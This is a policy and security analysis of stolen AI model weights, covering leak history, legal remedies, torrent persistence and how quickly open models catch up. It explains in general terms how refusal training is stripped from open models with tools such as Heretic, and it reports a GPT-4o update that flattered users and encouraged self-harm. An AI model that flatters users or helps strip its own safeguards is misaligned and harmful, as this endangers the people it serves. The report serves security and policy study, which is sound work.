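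None of the six cases shows that anyone can get terabytes out of a guarded cluster, and no public case has tested at full scale how well a model's size protects it. The LLaMA files totaled about a quarter of a terabyte, and Meta distributed them itself. Miqu's largest file would have fit within the 50 GB a year that RAND's SL4 limit would allow out for a one-terabyte model. The 2026 intruders took or viewed messages, account details and perhaps code, all much smaller than a frontier model.

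Evidence of motive is just as thin. No leaker in these cases has given a clear ideological reason, so citing them as examples of ideological leaks is guesswork. Ideological hackers exist in this field, but they don't necessarily want models to spread. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* describes a group that opposed AI-generated art and stole the logins of people who used an image generator. Publishing a better image model would have worked against the group's cause.

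A person who wants to expose a company may not need the weights at all. In November 2025, an intruder obtained source code from Suno, an AI music company. According to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, the code reportedly shows how the company collected millions of songs from the internet. Suno said that the code was mostly outdated. Still, the code was far smaller than a large model, and the public learned more from it about the company's behavior than it would have from the weights.

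Companies can also lose control of their property without a theft. In 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that the company had thousands of copies removed, but a programmer kept a version available by rewriting it in other programming languages. An employee is much less likely to publish a terabyte of weights by mistake, since the upload would take longer and be easier to notice, but a badly configured storage system could expose them.

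### The missing frontier case

As of early December 2026, no developer, government or independent researcher had publicly confirmed any theft of a closed frontier model's weights.

Some reports of "stolen" AI models describe distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three American agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese AI companies had used distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale. Distillation can transfer valuable abilities, but the original weights never leave the developer's servers.

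Security vendors' claims that criminals trade frontier weights on underground markets also need better support than an advertisement or an anonymous seller's word. A seller can easily rename an open-weight model and pass it off as a stolen one, and the rumour helps vendors sell protection. Confirmation from the developer would be much stronger evidence.

The earlier leaks suggest that publishing stolen weights would attract notice, though a secret sale might not. News outlets reported LLaMA's leak within days, and Mistral's chief executive identified Miqu in less than a week.

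So probably nobody has published a stolen frontier model yet, but that is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that five companies have each had a closed frontier model worth stealing since the LLaMA leak, 45 months ago. That gives about 19 company-years without a public leak. If each company had a constant 5% chance of a leak every year, the chance of seeing none would be:

0.95¹⁹ = 38%

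If each company had a 1% chance of a theft each year, the chance of seeing none over the whole period would be 83%. With a 15% annual chance, it would be about 5%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 15% a year or more at each company, but it does little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one. The calculation also assumes that the risk was the same every year. Since 2023, developers have strengthened their defences, while AI models have made break-ins faster, and there are too few cases to tell which change has mattered more.

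## Why published weights cannot be recalled

If someone published a frontier model's weights, the developer would lose control of the copies, control of how people use the model, and the legal protection that depends on secrecy. Most of the evidence on the first two losses comes from open-weight models that developers released lawfully, so it applies to stolen weights only by analogy. The analogy is strong for copying, because files copy the same way however they got online. It is weaker for use, because a lawful release comes with instructions, a licence and companies competing to host the model.

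### Withdrawing a service and recalling a file

A developer can withdraw a version of a closed model by loading a different one on its servers, and every user gets the replacement with their next request. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

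A government can also cut off access to a hosted model. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after Washington decided to block foreign access to it, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). The suspension worked because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic could switch off or restrict.

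A copy of the weights on someone else's disk runs without the developer's permission and doesn't update itself. The developer can publish a safer version and ask people to adopt it, but the old one keeps working, and the people the developer worries about most are the least likely to change. A hidden off switch wouldn't be reliable either, since whoever runs the weights also controls the software around them and can alter both.

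Deleting most of the copies doesn't help for long. Suppose 1,000 people hold a leaked model and the developer somehow gets 99% of them to delete it. Ten copies remain. If the number doubles every 22 hours, as in the earlier torrent example:

10 × 2⁷ = 1,280 copies after seven rounds, or about six and a half days

To recall the model, the developer would have to find every copy, including any on offline disks. Perrigo calls it "almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy" of an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Finding every copy is necessary only while people still want the file, which won't always be true.

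### How safeguards come off

Many of a closed model's safeguards are separate from its weights. Filters screen requests and answers, staff look for signs of misuse, and the company bans accounts. A thief who takes only the weights gets none of these protections. Some developers of open-weight models also publish filters, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable them.

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and that behavior is stored in its weights. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). People have since written software that finds and suppresses that part automatically. In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used one such tool, Heretic, to remove the restrictions from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes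 without special hardware, according to the Russian outlet The Insider.

Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that those models had more than 13 million downloads. These are his own figures, and the download count doesn't show how many people use the models, since one person may download several versions and automated systems may download many more.

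NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* found more than 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports that by July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as lacking safeguards. Uploaders choose the tags, and the same altered model often appears in several sizes, so the number of distinct models is probably lower. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj examined 8,608 collections of safety-modified models and found that most, unlike a terabyte model, were small enough to run on consumer hardware.

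#### What an altered model will do

Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reported in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that his team had tested 27 models by grading nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism or other violence. Overall, the models fully refused 57% of the requests. Other people had removed the safety training from two of the models, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The team asked single questions with no follow-up, so the test probably understates what a persistent user could get from an unaltered model. Only two altered models were tested, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap would be between altered and unaltered versions of a frontier model.

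A model that complies with harmful requests is dangerous only if it is also capable of fulfilling them. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

Removing refusals gets harder as models grow, and the altered model may perform worse, so size offers some protection, though perhaps not for long. Hadley notes that researchers have already demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and cites 2023 work that cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals to about 1% for less than $200. As with a missing architecture, only one capable group has to do the work and share the result.

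Many people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Police can use one to simulate an attack, and security researchers often need help that a closed model won't give. Weidmann says that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". But criminals want such models too, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), the first systematic study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites earlier findings that criminals increasingly use them to run the malicious services they offer.

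#### Knowledge the model never had

A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because a thief can't recover knowledge from the weights if the model never learned it. Casper and colleagues describe recent experiments in which such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and one filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. But a version of the method didn't work on gpt-oss, and nobody knows how to remove the ability to attack software while keeping the closely related ability to defend it. Someone with enough data could also train the model further to teach it what the developer left out.

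The developer of a closed model may see little need for filtering while its monitoring and account bans work well, but filtering would be one of the few protections left after a theft. Stolen weights could therefore be more dangerous than an openly released model of the same ability, if the open model's developer had prepared for people to tamper with it. It is unclear how many developers do prepare, and Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of how easily its refusals could be removed.

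### What the law can do after publication

The thief broke the law by taking the weights, and publishing them doesn't excuse that. It is less clear what the developer can demand from the thousands of strangers who copied the files afterwards.

Trade secret law is an obvious basis for a claim, since a closed model is valuable largely because other people don't have it. The federal definition in the U.S. Code (2021) requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information has economic value because it isn't generally known or easy to find out. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, also requires that the information be "actually secret". Weights on a guarded server should meet these conditions, but they probably no longer do once they are in a popular torrent.

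#### The DVD case

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over DVD encryption. An industry association licensed CSS, the system that encrypted films on DVD. A Norwegian teenager published DeCSS, a program that contained keys from CSS, and Andrew Bunner and others posted it on their websites. The association sued under California's trade secret law, and a trial court issued a preliminary order against publication.

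In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a website operator who knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained trade secrets improperly. The court held that an order against him didn't violate free speech as long as trade secret law justified the order, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether it did.

In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal ruled that the order banning publication of DeCSS was unlawful. The Los Angeles Times (2004) quoted the judges as saying that DeCSS was already so widespread when the association went to court that the technology "may have lost its trade-secrets status". *California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful*, a summary of the decision, explains that rapid and wide republication ended the secret, rather than the first posting.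 The association also couldn't show that lifting the order would harm it further.

So a developer that acts while only a few people have the files may keep its protection. But the torrent in the earlier example reached about 1,000 copies in nine days. The developer would need an emergency order almost immediately, and would have to know whom to name in it.

The precedent isn't conclusive, because it is one state court's ruling on a preliminary order and it concerned DeCSS, a short program that anyone could read. Very few people can do anything with a terabyte of weights, so a developer might argue that weights don't become "generally known" just because strangers have copies. That argument is weaker under the jury instruction, where the test is whether the information is known or readily available to people who could profit from it. Those people include rival companies, which could download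 the weights from a torrent. The developer would have a better claim to secrets that the files don't reveal, such as its training methods.

#### Copyright and takedowns

The association's technology also had legal protection that didn't depend on secrecy. The Los Angeles Times notes that in 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld a ban on publishing DeCSS. The ban relied on a law against tools for defeating copy protection, which wouldn't obviously apply to model weights.

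Copyright would help a developer because a work keeps its copyright even when people copy it without permission. But the law is unsettled on whether weights qualify. American copyright protects works by human authors, and an automated calculation produces the weights. A developer can argue that people contribute enough authorship by choosing the data and designing the process.

A host may remove files after a copyright notice without waiting for a court to rule, as GitHub did when Meta sent a notice about LLaMA. But a notice can't remove a model from a torrent network, because the developer would have to pursue each person sharing the files, often in other countries. Legal action is therefore much more effective at keeping a stolen model out of respectable businesses than at removing it from the internet.

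### Torrents that nobody seeds

Published weights can become unavailable even though no one can recall them. Files disappear from the internet all the time, and people can download a torrent only while someone is still sharing it. The website llama.garden, which lists torrents of open models, has a form for reporting torrents that have no seeders.

Volunteers have started archives to deal with this problem. Park's forum post *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only torrent site that first appears in the Internet Archive in November 2026. Members earn credit for seeding models, at four times the usual rate if theirs is the only copy left. The site also publishes enough information about each torrent for someone else to restart it if the site closes.

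The archive is small, and it is better evidence of what its members want to keep than of how much they could keep. On 30 November it listed 33 entries totalling about 936 GB, and 23 of them were abliterated models. A one-terabyte frontier model would take up more space than the entire catalogue. The originals were all still on Hugging Face the next day, so no model had yet depended on the archive to stay available. LibreAGI accepts only models that have certain open licences and match a public Hugging Face page, so a stolen model wouldn't qualify.

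People determined to keep uncensored models available still depend heavily on one company, Hugging Face. In May 2026, the Heretic Project rated its own arrangements for distributing models red because everything centred on Hugging Face, apart from a few copies on ModelScope, a Chinese site. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool accessible in case such sites removed abliterated models.

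So an obscure model may well vanish. The chance that a torrent survives depends mostly on how many people start out with a copy. If *n* people have one, and each has an independent chance *s* of still sharing it a year later, then:

P(at least one still shares it) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With *s* at 10%, a torrent with ten holders has a 65% chance of surviving the year. With 100 holders, the chance is above 99.99%. These estimates are too optimistic because the holders' decisions aren't independent. When a better model comes out, many of them may delete the old one in the same week to free up a terabyte of disk space.

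A stolen frontier model would be famous, and researchers, collectors, rival companies and intelligence agencies would all have reasons to keep a copy. Some would never share it, but a torrent without seeders can come back whenever one person with a complete copy reconnects. The developer can't make people lose interest, and it would never know whether every copy had been deleted.

### How quickly a leaked model falls behind

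Even if the published files survive, open-weight models may soon match them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cyber tasks it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months.

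If this pattern holds, a leak gives the public something it would have had within about half a year anyway. The harm added by the leak is therefore only the harm done in the meantime, plus any lasting effects. A commentary on Lawfare, an American site about law and security, goes further, calling efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to focus on better cybersecurity, on the grounds that everyone will eventually have such a model on their desk.

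This argument makes the theft of an ordinary commercial model less alarming. But the estimates measure the gap from the closed model's release, and a thief might take a model that its developer has never released. If the developer had been using it internally for three months, the same pattern would have open models catching up seven to ten months after the leak, or later if the developer never meant to release it.

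The gap could also grow. Uren suspected in July that the period of highly capable open releases was ending, because the US was considering sanctions on Chinese developers and China was considering export controls. The period hadn't ended by early December, when Amazon released Ergo. If governments do restrict open weights, a leaked model would keep its lead longer, and a thief who believes in openness would have a stronger motive.

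A better model also doesn't make a leaked one less able to do harm, as Nevo pointed out. Whether the danger fades depends on whether its targets change. Developers with better models can find and repair the software flaws that a leaked model can find, which makes the old model less useful to an attacker, at least against people who install the repairs. Human bodies don't change in this way, so help with a biological weapon would be about as dangerous several years later.

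That also limits the Lawfare argument. Better defences are worth building in any case, but a leak takes away some of the time defenders need to build them, even if everyone would have had an equivalent model a few months later.

### What still limits the harm

Hosting companies can make a stolen model harder to find. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access, and in early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that other models from the same creator stayed up, and that the company wouldn't explain why. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that the site also removed some tools for making fake pornography after journalists asked about them, but that many others remained.

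Files removed from one site can also reappear on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users uploaded thousands of image models to Hugging Face after Civitai, another hosting site, banned such models under pressure from payment processors. Hosts would probably be stricter with a stolen frontier model, whose owner wants it removed, than with an altered open model, whose licence usually allows people to modify and share it.

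Companies that rent out computing power matter more than hosts if the model is too large for people's own machines. Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", and the barrier disappears once someone with enough hardware offers the model as a service. He wants companies that run models for others to check customers who use models stripped of their safeguards at scale. Some companies will sell access to such models instead. Abliteration.ai already does this with altered open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, and says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Such a company would take a greater legal risk with a stolen model, but might accept it in a country where the developer is unlikely to win in court.

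The cost of suitable servers also limits the number of users, though it does little against a government or a well-funded criminal group.

A developer that notices a theft before the weights appear in public might still have time to help others prepare. It could give the people who maintain important software access to the same model on its own servers, and warn governments about what the model can do. Z.ai took a similar step before a planned release in August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access in controlled conditions. After a theft, the developer would have to admit the theft early to do this, perhaps while it still hoped to catch the thief quietly. It would lose less time if it had already decided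 whom to call and tested what its model can do without refusals.
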